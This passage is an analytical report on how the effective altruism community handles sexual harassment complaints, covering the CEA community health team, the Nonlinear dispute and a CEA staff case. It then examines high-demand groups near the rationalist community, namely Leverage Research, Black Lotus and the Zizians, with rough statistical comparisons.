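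*EA sexual harassment* (2026), a forum post, uses reports to examine whether the movement is worse than average. Its author judged that 3 to 6 of the cases the community health team handled in a year around 2021 clearly involved sexual misconduct, which is 0.03 to 0.13 per cent of the 4,700 to 10,000 effective altruists. Each year, the sexual misconduct offices at Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive reports equal to 0.6 to 2 per cent of the university's population and open formal investigations equal to 0.09 to 0.17 per cent of it.

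The comparison can't carry much weight, because

reported rate = true rate × share of incidents reported

If effective altruists reported about a tenth as many incidents as students, harassment could be a tenth as common among them, or it could be equally common and they could be a tenth as likely to report it. American universities require many of their staff to pass on what they hear, while CEA's team has no such requirement. Changes to the reporting process can also raise the number of reports. Durham University, for example, rose to or near the top of British rankings for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier.

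An event organiser who replied to the post thought the comparison largely irrelevant. If the usual rate of harassment was 10 per cent and the rate at her events was 0.2 or 40 per cent, she would want to know why. If it was 8 per cent, she would work on reducing it rather than write a memo about being no worse than average. She added that effective altruists don't base their standards for giving or eating meat on what most people do. Her argument is a good reason to act, but anyone choosing what to do still needs to know whether the cause is specific to the movement.

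CEA's team had begun to look for better evidence. Low announced a study in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women...* after women wrote what she called very sad posts on the forum in late 2022. The study, which was also meant to cover non-binary and trans members, involved about 40 interviews and an analysis of survey data. The 2026 post reports finding no published results.

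### The community health team

Someone who has a bad experience at an EA event, or with another effective altruist, can write to the community health team, anonymously if they wish. The team has limited powers. Wise (2022) lists its possible responses in *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*: doing nothing, talking to the person about their behaviour, keeping them out of CEA's events, telling other groups or organisations and, very rarely, warning the public.

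If the person who complains agrees, Wise tells the accused what was said and asks for their side. The two usually agree on the basic facts but interpret them differently. Often, though, the person who complained doesn't want the accused to know that anyone has. Wise illustrates this with "Steve", a composite of several real cases. A former partner found him intimidating in an argument, and people in places where he had lived called him pushy. When he applied to attend EA Global, Wise told him that he could not come to CEA's events and that she could not tell him why.

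Wise admits that this will sometimes be unfair, since her view of a case can change a good deal once she hears the other side. She weighs the harm to the accused if the complaint is false against the harm to others if it is true. In symbols, she should act if

p > F / (F + H)

Here p is the probability that the complaint is true, F is the harm that the measure does to an innocent person, and H is the harm it prevents if the person is guilty. If a quiet ban from conferences has an F of 1 and an H of 4, a 20 per cent chance of guilt justifies it. Publicly naming the person might have an F of 16, which would require an 80 per cent chance of guilt if H were still 4. This is why Wise prefers private measures. But a quiet ban prevents less harm than public naming, because the person can still go to house parties in Berkeley.

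Wise published anonymous summaries of all the cases from about a year. She counted 19, but the list has 20 entries. She kept two people out of conferences, and moderators removed a third from a Facebook group. Four cases ended with no action. In three cases, grantmakers wanted advice about an applicant or project, so what the team hears can affect someone's income. In one case, the victim of a past sexual assault did not want the person responsible removed or named. Wise met that person and said she would warn others if there was any further violation.

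TIME quoted Wise's remark that people should get "a second or third chance". The same month, she added a note saying she had meant things like inappropriate comments, not assault.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) sets out what the team may pass on. The team generally follows the wishes of the person who complains, even if that means doing nothing. It makes exceptions for legal duties and for serious danger, which had led it to break a confidence once since 2015. The team also admits to a few mistakes, some of which happened because it had not asked how much confidentiality a person expected.

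The longest exception concerned Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity at the time. If the accused worked there, the charity might discipline them even if the victim didn't want it to. The policy therefore let people email an assistant, before giving any details, to ask whether the accused was on the charity's staff. They could use a throwaway address and hide the name in a list of several others.

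According to Wise, Low and Darnell's *Contact people for the EA community*, three people shared the job of taking complaints by September 2024. A person with a conflict involving one of them could write to another, but all three worked for the same organisation. The team had considered leaving CEA or its parent charity, according to its update *Community Health & Special Projects*, but in August 2024 it was still part of both.

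### Private warnings

Much of what members know about one another never reaches the team. Instead, friends warn each other about whom to avoid. These warnings are quick and need no proof, and victims can choose whom to confide in. But newcomers, who need the warnings most, have the fewest friends to give them, and the accused may never learn why people stopped inviting them.

Rumours also lose detail as they travel. One of the grantmakers in Wise's list had heard a vague report of misconduct by someone in her field. She traced it to its source and found that the original complaint was less serious than the rumour suggested. Several people repeating one story can also be mistaken for independent witnesses.

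### The Nonlinear dispute

Some people publish their accusations because they think private channels have failed. The most closely argued example concerns Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who worked for LessWrong's operator, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The post relied mainly on two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled with the founders, who paid their living costs and a small stipend and controlled much of their social life. They alleged that the arrangement had left them isolated, financially dependent and afraid of retaliation.

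Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information, had not tried to give a balanced picture, and had a fairly low bar for sharing what he found. He suggested that they first imagine the worst credible things such a search would turn up about an ordinary organisation, and then judge whether his findings were worse.

His advice can be applied to the number of complaints. Nonlinear stressed that they came from 2 of its 21 employees. Suppose that each employee has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a decent organisation with a serious grievance, and a 20 per cent chance at a bad one. The chance of exactly two such grievances among 21 employees is then about 20 per cent at the decent organisation and 12 per cent at the bad one, so two complaints are slight evidence that the organisation is decent. But this assumes that all 21 worked under similar conditions. If only four of them had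 lived with the founders, and both complaints came from those four, two complaints from that group would be about eleven times as likely at the bad organisation.

Within days Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims in the post. Chloe, using the same pseudonym, wrote a long comment about her experiences. On 15 September Pace announced he had finished his investigation and did not intend to work on it further.

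Kat Woods, one of the founders, published the full reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, in December. She argued that the two employees had wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted, and that one of them, Alice, had accused 28 people of abuse, including most of her previous employers. If Alice did accuse that many people, that is a reason to give her uncorroborated claims less weight, but it has no bearing on Chloe's. The two sides also gave very different accounts of a dispute over food. Alice said that while she was ill, the founders had refused to get her vegan food and she had barely eaten for two days. Nonlinear said they had got her some or offered to cook it. Some readers who had sided with Alice became less sure of her after that.

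Pace's critics thought he should have delayed publication by the week Nonlinear had requested to collect its evidence. In "Effective Aspersions", the blogger TracingWoodgrains argued that no careful newspaper would refuse to look at evidence that might clear the people it was about to accuse. Pace's defenders answered that the former employees feared retaliation, that Nonlinear had threatened to sue for libel, and that delay would have given the stronger side time to apply pressure. Nonlinear's request was reasonable, because a week's delay would have done readers little harm and Nonlinear's reply would have reached the people who read the accusation.

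Other readers debated how equally the two sides had been treated. One asked why Pace could name the founders while everyone had to protect the accusers' names. Another noted that Pace's method also excluded some evidence against Nonlinear, because he had reason to omit stories that nobody could document. LessWrong's index of the dispute, *Nonlinear (org)*, lists the accusation at 323 karma, TracingWoodgrains's critique at 188 and Nonlinear's reply at 104. These scores measure attention at least as much as judgement, because the accusation reached people while the story was new. Pace had stopped investigating long before the reply appeared, and no one with authority over both sides ever ruled on the 85 disputed claims.

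### When the complaint is about the Centre

The formal channels failed a member of CEA's own staff. Frances Lorenz, who helped to organise its EA Global conferences, described what happened in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published in February 2026. In November 2024 a colleague wrote a long document describing her rape, which was unrelated to her work, and speculating about her mental health. He sent it to the human resources department, the chief executive and three others. At least 11 of the organisation's roughly 50 people eventually had access to it. She learned of it only because one recipient told her unofficially.

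Lorenz asked the community health team for help. As she understood it, the team tried to step in, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied that the matter belonged to human resources. This is consistent with CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which states that the team is not CEA's human resources department. But the people she would have had to complain to had read the document themselves.

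Nine months after the document began to circulate, Lorenz filed a formal complaint. An outside lawyer concluded in October 2025 that she had suffered harassment. CEA ordered her and the colleague she had complained about not to have contact, although they worked in the same office, and staff suggested measures such as separate walking routes and mealtimes. Lorenz resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the document amounted to sexual harassment under British law, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He found no evidence that managers had recognised it as harassment and ignored it, and Lorenz has made the same point to readers who assumed otherwise.

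CEA then began a process that led to the colleague's resignation. CEA hired an experienced human resources manager, adopted a policy on personal relationships at work and reached a settlement with Lorenz that left her free to publish. She can't tell whether the second investigation or her stated plan to write about the case led to this.

Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, who had received the document, apologised publicly. He said that the colleague had submitted it as a complaint about someone else's behaviour, and that staff had focused on handling that complaint confidentially. He called CEA's failure to investigate sooner a serious mistake and thought it naive to expect training alone to fix the problem. Lorenz replied that a document shared with 11 people was hardly a confidential complaint. Some readers thought it normal for human resources to consult lawyers and the chief operating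 officer, and blamed the colleague for the wider circulation. Neither view explains why nobody who read the document raised the alarm.

In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (2026) announced in October that she, Sarah Gokhale and a doctoral student called Geetha were collecting reports of harassment and discrimination through confidential calls. They accept first-hand accounts and corroborated second-hand ones, and share nothing without permission unless someone is in imminent danger. They plan to ask Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and other funders to require the organisations they support to meet minimum standards.

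A funder that supplies most of a field's money can impose rules that no forum or complaints team could, so this may work where appeals to individual employers have not. It would do less for complaints about the funders themselves. Gokhale works for Coefficient Giving, though she is taking part in a personal capacity. Because the collection will contain only incidents, with no count of people who have none to report, it can show funders how complaints go wrong but not how common harassment is.

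## High-demand groups: Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

A funder can withhold money from an employer that handles complaints badly, but it has much less influence over a group whose members get their home, work, friends and beliefs from one another. Perhaps half a dozen such groups have formed around the rationalist community. The three best known to outsiders are Leverage Research, a research organisation; Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp; and the Zizians, a loose circle whose alleged members face murder charges in three states.

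### What makes a group high-demand

A high-demand group claims most of a member's time, loyalty and relationships. Unlike "cult", the term leaves open whether the group does any harm.

The sociologist Lewis Coser described the extreme form in *Greedy Institutions* (1974). Most people in modern societies divide their loyalty among an employer, a family, friends and perhaps a church, each of which accepts that the others have a claim too. Leaders of a greedy institution seek undivided loyalty. Coser's examples included the Jesuits, Lenin's Bolsheviks and live-in servants. These institutions relied on willing devotion and weak ties to anyone else, especially a spouse, rather than on physical confinement. Coser noticed that celibacy and compulsory promiscuity serve the same purpose, since both stop members from forming couples who put each other first.

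| | Strict organisation | High-demand group | Abusive relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A hospital that trains surgeons | A research group whose staff live, work and date together | A partner who controls the money and the friendships |
| Claim on the person | Long hours and obedience at work | Time, friendships and beliefs about oneself | Obedience to one person in everything |
| Outside ties | Mostly left alone | Weakened, on purpose or by accident | Cut on purpose |
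| Outside check | Regulators, courts, patients | Often none | Often none |
| Cost of leaving | A career | Job, home, friends and purpose at once | Home and money, sometimes safety |

The sociologist Evan Stark used the term "coercive control" in 2007 for the pattern in the last column, in which one partner isolates the other, regulates daily life and punishes disobedience, often with little physical violence. A high-demand group may contain several such relationships or none. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, demanded a lot of its residents, and some of them remember their lives improving there.

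### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011. The organisation ran two of the first large gatherings of effective altruists, in 2013 and 2014, and its staff hoped to understand the mind well enough to improve people and, through them, society. The fullest account of daily life at Leverage is in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which Asterisk published in August 2025. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, wrote it after interviewing ten people with links to Leverage, Black Lotus, the Zizians or similar groups.

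Leverage's researchers began with Connection Theory, which purported to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of individual minds and filled them in through "belief reporting", in which people set a firm intention to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. In "debugging" sessions, a trainer used these tools to find and remove the causes of someone's problems. Some sessions lasted six hours or more.

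The method could do damage even when everyone meant well, because nothing in it distinguished a hidden belief from a passing mood. Suppose a man who is annoyed with his girlfriend reports that he doesn't love her. The chart now lists this as one of his beliefs. He trusts the chart more than his own feelings, so he ends the relationship, and the break-up seems to confirm the chart.

When researchers noticed that Connection Theory left much unexplained, they turned to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. "Demons" began as a metaphor for these processes, but many researchers later took the occult more literally. Deciding who should fetch the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Existing quarrels became mixed up with these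 beliefs, and factions used rituals against one another.

Other teams stayed fairly ordinary. One wrote about the broad course of human history and another incubated a cryptocurrency, Reserve. But the teams kept their research secret from one another, so the ordinary ones could not act as a check on the rest, and the troubled ones came to suspect sabotage. Leverage also disliked firing people and moved them between teams instead, including people the methods were hurting and people who were hurting others.

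Leverage fits Coser's description closely, although nobody seems to have planned it. Researchers lived together, which saved money, and mostly made friends and dated within the group. The organisation provided meals and transport and dealt with their post. When a debugging session left someone in distress, colleagues helped. Some researchers found themselves helpless in the wider world after they left.

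Most outsiders learned of this in October 2021, when Zoe Curzi, a former staff member, published "My Experience with Leverage Research". She described hours-long sessions in which her team tried to identify and expel a demon they believed a rival team had planted in them. She also described feeling pressure to keep quiet after the old organisation broke up in 2019. Anders publicly expressed regret about her experience. Leverage, by then a smaller institute that studied the history of science, investigated its own past and reported in 2022 that a small number of people had had very bad experiences, while many others valued their time there.

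An organisation that investigates itself has an obvious interest in such a finding, but Brennan's interviewees also said that experiences varied enormously between teams. They did not put the blame on one person, and they described teams in which the people running the punishing sessions were suffering too. If nine people in ten did well at Leverage and the tenth left badly hurt, the average would still look good.

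### Black Lotus

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, a group that built a camp at Burning Man, the annual arts festival in the Nevada desert. Its members borrowed ideas from sources including *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game whose heroes reshape reality by force of will. They hoped to cut through social convention and take charge of their lives. Because they believed Dill understood these ideas best, he gained a great deal of control over them.

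Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others about it. He said that men made choices mostly to get sex, and women mostly to get resources for their children. If someone outside the camp did something kind or became popular, Dill would explain the selfish motive behind it. Nobody could disprove this theory, because a person can invent a selfish motive for any act. Members therefore couldn't use it to predict what people would do, which is the fault Yudkowsky had in mind when he asked that beliefs "pay rent". One of Brennan's interviewees thought this cynicism did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again.

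Dill had an effective way of handling dissent. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others what they thought. If three told him he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent the one who agreed to talk to the objector. Suppose that each follower has only a 25 per cent chance of taking his side, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of four does so is

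1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

The objector would then usually meet someone who sincerely defended Dill and, without anyone having to lie, would never hear about the other three.

In September 2018 former partners publicly accused Dill of abuse. No court appears to have ruled on the accusations. CFAR had let him take part in its events, and an alumni dispute panel had looked into complaints about him without excluding him. CFAR banned him after the accusations became public and later published an account of its own mistakes. The panel's members came from the same social world as Dill and the women who accused him, so they had the same difficulty as the housemates and mediators in the TIME cases.

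Some members don't regret the camp. One still cherishes the times when Dill was away. Another had spent years in a dead-end job when Dill told him he was clever enough to run the building work. He worked sixteen-hour days leading a team of a dozen, and he was good at it.

### The Zizians

Outsiders gave the name "Zizians" to a group of friends and readers of Ziz LaSota, who wrote a blog about ethics and the mind. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that, according to her lawyers, LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

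LaSota, a computer engineer from Alaska, moved to the Bay Area to join the rationalists and effective altruists. In 2017 she began recruiting people for a "Rationalist Fleet", who would live on boats to escape the region's rents. One of the boats was an old tugboat that they sailed down from Alaska. She fell out with MIRI and CFAR, which she accused of discriminating against trans women and ignoring animals, and CFAR stopped inviting her after several of its staff raised concerns. In November 2019 she and three others protested in robes and masks at a CFAR retreat in Sonoma County, and the police arrested all four. An anonymous rationalist then published the warning in which the name "Zizians" first appeared. The protesters sued the county over the arrests, and a court dismissed the case.

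The Zizians combine anarchism, transhumanism and veganism, which they treat as an absolute duty. They believe that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders, and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake. According to Brennan, they also argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened, and this has been their most consequential belief.

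Investigators link the group to six deaths, two of which were deaths of its own associates.

| Date and place | Who died | Charges | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate, shot by the landlord Curtis Lind during an alleged attack on him | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, with her murder, on the theory that the attack caused the shooting | Trial due to start in January 2027; Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty |
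| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, with murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind, due to testify about the 2022 attack | Maximilian Snyder, with murder | No verdict |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate | Teresa Youngblut, with murder and other offences | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

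No jury has returned a verdict on any of these deaths. The closest thing to a conviction is a plea of no contest to misdemeanour charges, which one of the four protesters entered in April 2026 over the 2019 protest. That person told Rolling Stone that they had broken with the others in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and reporters have not linked them to any of the killings.

The Pennsylvania case was the last to produce charges. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!" The district attorney said Rita Zajko had texted her daughter Michelle a few hours earlier to apologise for their estrangement. He thinks Michelle did not act alone and may not have fired the shots, and he concedes there is no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*). Michelle has suggested in court filings that her father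 killed her mother and then himself. She is also charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland.

In September 2025, Youngblut, then 21, pleaded not guilty in Vermont to four new charges, including murder in the shooting of a Border Patrol agent (NHPR, 2025). VTDigger (2026) reported in February 2026 that prosecutors and defence lawyers had jointly asked for more time. The two sides were still arguing about the exchange of evidence at a hearing in September 2026.

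LaSota is not charged with killing anyone. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and Daniel Blank, and all three face state charges of trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a separate federal charge of being an armed fugitive. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* counted seven defendants in three states in early 2026, before Pennsylvania became the fourth state. Hearings on whether defendants are fit to stand trial have slowed several cases.

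### What the groups had in common

Brennan set out to explain why a community devoted to clear thinking had produced such groups. Brennan knew some of the interviewees personally, including exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These relationships made them unusually frank, but may also have made some findings harder for Brennan to accept or publish. All the interviewees also knew how each group had ended, and people who look back on a disaster tend to see causes in events that may not have contributed to it.

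Two contrasting cases reduce that problem. Benton House recruited talented young rationalists, and its residents learned to program, wrote LessWrong posts and played guessing games. Like Leverage, CFAR developed exercises for improving thought, but it did not end up in the same state. The table compares all five groups on the causes Brennan proposes, using rough judgements from the interviews.

| Suspected cause | Leverage | Black Lotus | Zizians | Benton House | CFAR |
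|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of the Sequences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerable recruits | Some | Some | Some | Some | Not reported |
| Acting on an untested theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Tried out first |
| Long talk about members' own minds | In the worst teams | Partly | Probably | No | Brief, mostly with outsiders |
| Isolation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
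| Very high stakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Brennan reads the Sequences as promising an art of thinking that can make its students happy, brilliant and fit to shape humanity's future. Some readers arrive hoping that a trustworthy authority will remake them and give them a part in the plan. Instead they find ordinary people who recommend basic statistics and a good workbook on cognitive behavioural therapy. This may well explain who was looking for a group like Leverage. But the same promise drew people to Benton House and CFAR, and most readers of the Sequences never join a high-demand group. The Sequences also include a warning, the 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult". Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community projects and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

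Vulnerability has more to do with how badly people get hurt. Many members of the troubled groups were poor, unemployed or survivors of abuse. Trans people were over-represented, which Brennan attributes to families cutting them off and the difficulty of finding friends who accept them. Mike Blume of Benton House was lonely, unemployed and, by his own account, depressed when he joined, yet he became a programmer who now gives to charity. The researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group, depending on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. Money is a large part of that security, since someone who lost a job and housing on the same day had to pay Berkeley rent, and probably a deposit, before finding new work.

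One interviewee thought that early rationalists had helped such people but stopped once they had their own lives in order, leaving newcomers to rely on anyone who offered help. Brennan was not convinced, arguing that the early community also failed people and that the present one supports many.

### Long arguments and high stakes

Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously and pursue their goals by unusual means. Together, these habits make mistakes more harmful. If an argument has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely to be right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). That may be enough to justify writing a paper about the conclusion, but it is a poor basis for irreversible action.

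The Zizians' rule about threats shows how an argument can be valid in a seminar and fail in a car park. In the kind of decision theory that Yudkowsky developed, agents who can predict one another may do well by committing never to give in, because a blackmailer who foresees refusal has no reason to start. Suppose that yielding to a threat costs 10 units and fighting back costs 100. A person who always yields faces every threat. A person who always fights faces only a share *t* of them, because some would-be threateners foresee the fight and give up. Fighting is the cheaper policy only if

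100 × t < 10

or in other words only if more than nine threateners in ten back down in advance. A landlord who is owed rent and an officer who stops a car rarely know the other person's policy, and they have their own reasons to go ahead. The share *t* is then close to 1, and the policy costs about ten times as much as yielding. It also counts a lawful demand for rent as a threat, which decision theory has nothing to say about. Many people find this family of theories persuasive on paper and have never hurt anyone.

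High stakes make weak steps look acceptable. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would do extraordinary things once he had overcome his personal difficulties, so that any amount of their time, money or affection was well spent on him. In consequentialist terms, the sacrifice is worth making if

p × V > c

where *p* is the chance that it works, *V* the value of what follows and *c* the cost. If *V* is the survival of eight billion people, even a one-in-a-billion chance is worth eight lives on average, and no personal cost looks large. But the same sum works for anyone who claims to be indispensable. It also leaves out the chance that the help does harm, which is just as hard to estimate and can cancel the benefit. Brennan suggests that rationalists revive "ethical injunctions", Yudkowsky's term for acts a person should refuse even when an argument for them seems good.

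Believing that AI may soon destroy humanity has a similar effect on people who can't get work on the problem. Some drift between small grants, and a few attach themselves to any group that offers them a role. Yet high stakes can also help people. Blume got up in the mornings at Benton House because, as he put it, "the lightcone depends on me getting out of bed" (rationalists call the future of the observable universe the lightcone). He then learned to program. Leverage's worst teams and the Zizians had equally grand aims but no particular task, so they treated small things as very important. An interviewee who knew the Zizians thought that a gunfight and an argument about the washing-up could seem about equally serious to them.

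### Inward talk and isolation

Brennan asked interviewees what an ordinary day was like. People in and near troubled groups described ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last crisp was a sign of selfishness, while people from Benton House remembered learning to drive. Brennan concludes that groups do well when they work on something in the outside world and badly when they mostly discuss their own members' feelings and motives. A group can clearly see when it fails at an outside task, but hours of talk can make any disagreement seem both profound and impossible to settle.

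Leverage offers the best evidence for this, because its teams had the same founder, housing and general outlook. The cryptocurrency team stayed fairly healthy, while even insiders regarded the teams that spent their days on debugging as more cult-like. But nobody assigned people to teams at random. Researchers who preferred ten hours of talk about the mind may have chosen the debugging teams, and colleagues already in conflict have more to talk about. Black Lotus is harder for the theory to explain. The camp had a demanding outside project, building a structure that had to stand up in the desert, and its builders gained real skills from it, but the project did not protect them or anyone else from Dill.

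CFAR usually tried its exercises on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped any exercise that didn't seem to help. This sounds like a useful safeguard, but Brennan notes that CFAR sometimes failed to keep teaching, management and therapy separate. Days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher whom Brennan also interviewed, published an essay comparing her own time around MIRI and CFAR with Curzi's. Others who had been there disputed much of the comparison.

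Isolation cuts people off from those who might tell them that a belief is odd. One interviewee's test of whether a project is a cult was "You leave the house regularly." The rationalist community was partly responsible for the isolation at Leverage. Researchers got tired of defending their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them and lost touch with the people best placed to notice that something was wrong. Brennan therefore advises friends of someone in a troubled group to keep up ordinary conversation and not make them defend the group. This advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the private warnings described earlier, which work by getting people to stay away.

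### Beliefs or control?

Academics who study abusive groups often argue that sleep loss, isolation, threats and a manipulative leader cause the harm, almost regardless of what the group believes. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed about their own groups, insisting that the beliefs were the main cause and that isolation made things worse.

The Zizians are the strongest case for blaming the beliefs. They defended their view of threats in writing long before anyone accused them of violence. Brennan is certain that this view led them to stab their landlord and shoot at the police, but that is a claim about motive in cases that no jury has heard. Brennan also argues that nobody could have controlled Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. But reporters found that Snyder had apparently applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut, another alleged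 member, who could also have influenced him.

Former members' testimony about whether they believed or were manipulated is also open to doubt. Saying "I believed it" preserves more dignity than saying "they manipulated me", and someone under effective control might not notice it. But academics who start from the theory of control can explain away any belief that members report.

If the control account is right, members should begin to doubt once they are away from the group, whereas the belief account implies that they should not. CBS News described a Maryland hearing in January 2026, eleven months after the arrests, at which LaSota, Zajko and Blank all said they did not need protection from one another. Zajko, whom the authorities had kept apart from the other two, said, "We're adults. We have work to do, and we want to do our ..." This fits the belief account, but co-defendants also have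 legal reasons to stay united, and eleven months may be too short for doubts to appear.

Black Lotus suggests that the choice is partly false. Dill's control depended on his theory of human nature, which gave members a reason to distrust anyone who might have contradicted him. At Leverage, belief in demons made secrecy between teams seem prudent, and the secrecy protected the belief. Taylor told Brennan how people who set out to think for themselves can end up dependent on someone else: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Because they have rejected mainstream experts, they have fewer ways to find out that the new authority is wrong.

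### Do rationalists produce more of these groups?

One interviewee doubted that there was anything to explain, arguing that abuse, bad workplaces and even murder happen everywhere, and that rationalists are just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Far more journalists cover a murder when it has a philosophical justification.

To test this, a researcher would need to know the number of groups and the number of rationalists, along with the same figures for a comparison population. The only available count of groups is Brennan's "perhaps half a dozen". If they appeared over fifteen years and lasted about five years each, around two existed at any one time. The psychologist Margaret Singer guessed in the 1990s that the United States had 3,000 to 5,000 cults, or between 1.1 and 1.9 for every 100,000 people in a population of about 265 million.

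| Who counts as a rationalist | Assumed number | Groups per 100,000 people | Compared with 1.5 for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose social life is mostly rationalist | 1,000 | 200 | About 130 times |
| People active online or at meetups | 10,000 | 20 | About 13 times |
| Regular readers of the blogs | 100,000 | 2 | Slightly higher |

The difference ranges from almost none to enormous, depending on who counts as a member. That choice changes the result a hundredfold, while chance accounts for about a sixfold range. If six groups appeared, the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13.

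The comparison has other weaknesses. Singer's figure was a guess, and her idea of a cult may not match Brennan's idea of a dysfunctional group. Brennan says that some of the half-dozen caused no harm beyond bad opinions, so a count of harmful groups would be lower. Rationalists also write extensively about their own lives, which may make their groups easier to notice. If observers have missed nine in ten comparable groups elsewhere, the excess among the 1,000 core members falls from 130 times to 13, and the excess among the 10,000 almost disappears.

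Still, the narrow definition is arguably the relevant one, because these groups recruited heavily among people who had moved to the Bay Area to be near other rationalists, not among people elsewhere who only read the blogs. By that definition, the rate of high-demand groups is probably well above the American average. But that average includes children, retirees and settled families, who seldom join such groups. A fairer comparison would be with other young people who leave home for an expensive city and a cause, such as political radicals or followers of the Bay Area's many self-discovery movements, but nobody has counted the high-demand groups among them.

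Prosecutors accuse alleged Zizians of killing four people outside the group. If the charges are true, this circle was extraordinarily dangerous, but the killings are almost no evidence about the other 9,980 or so people in a community of about 10,000. The American homicide rate is roughly 6 per 100,000 people a year, so 10,000 random Americans would commit about nine killings in fifteen years. Educated professionals kill much less often, and at a tenth of the national rate, 10,000 of them would commit about one. The four alleged killings also come from a single circle with overlapping suspects, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

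Counting households and organisations would work better than counting people. If the community has had between 60 and 150 houses and small organisations, an assumption that builds on Sabien's count of group houses, six troubled ones would be 4 to 10 per cent of them. A researcher could list the houses and organisations of rationalists and those of, say, climate activists or start-up founders in the same city, and ask former members of each the same questions. The questions would have to cover failures that got no publicity, because magazines rarely report on a house that made three people miserable and then dissolved.

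Someone deciding whether to move into a particular house can use Brennan's advice without waiting for that study. Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be wary of joining a high-demand group if they have nowhere else to go.
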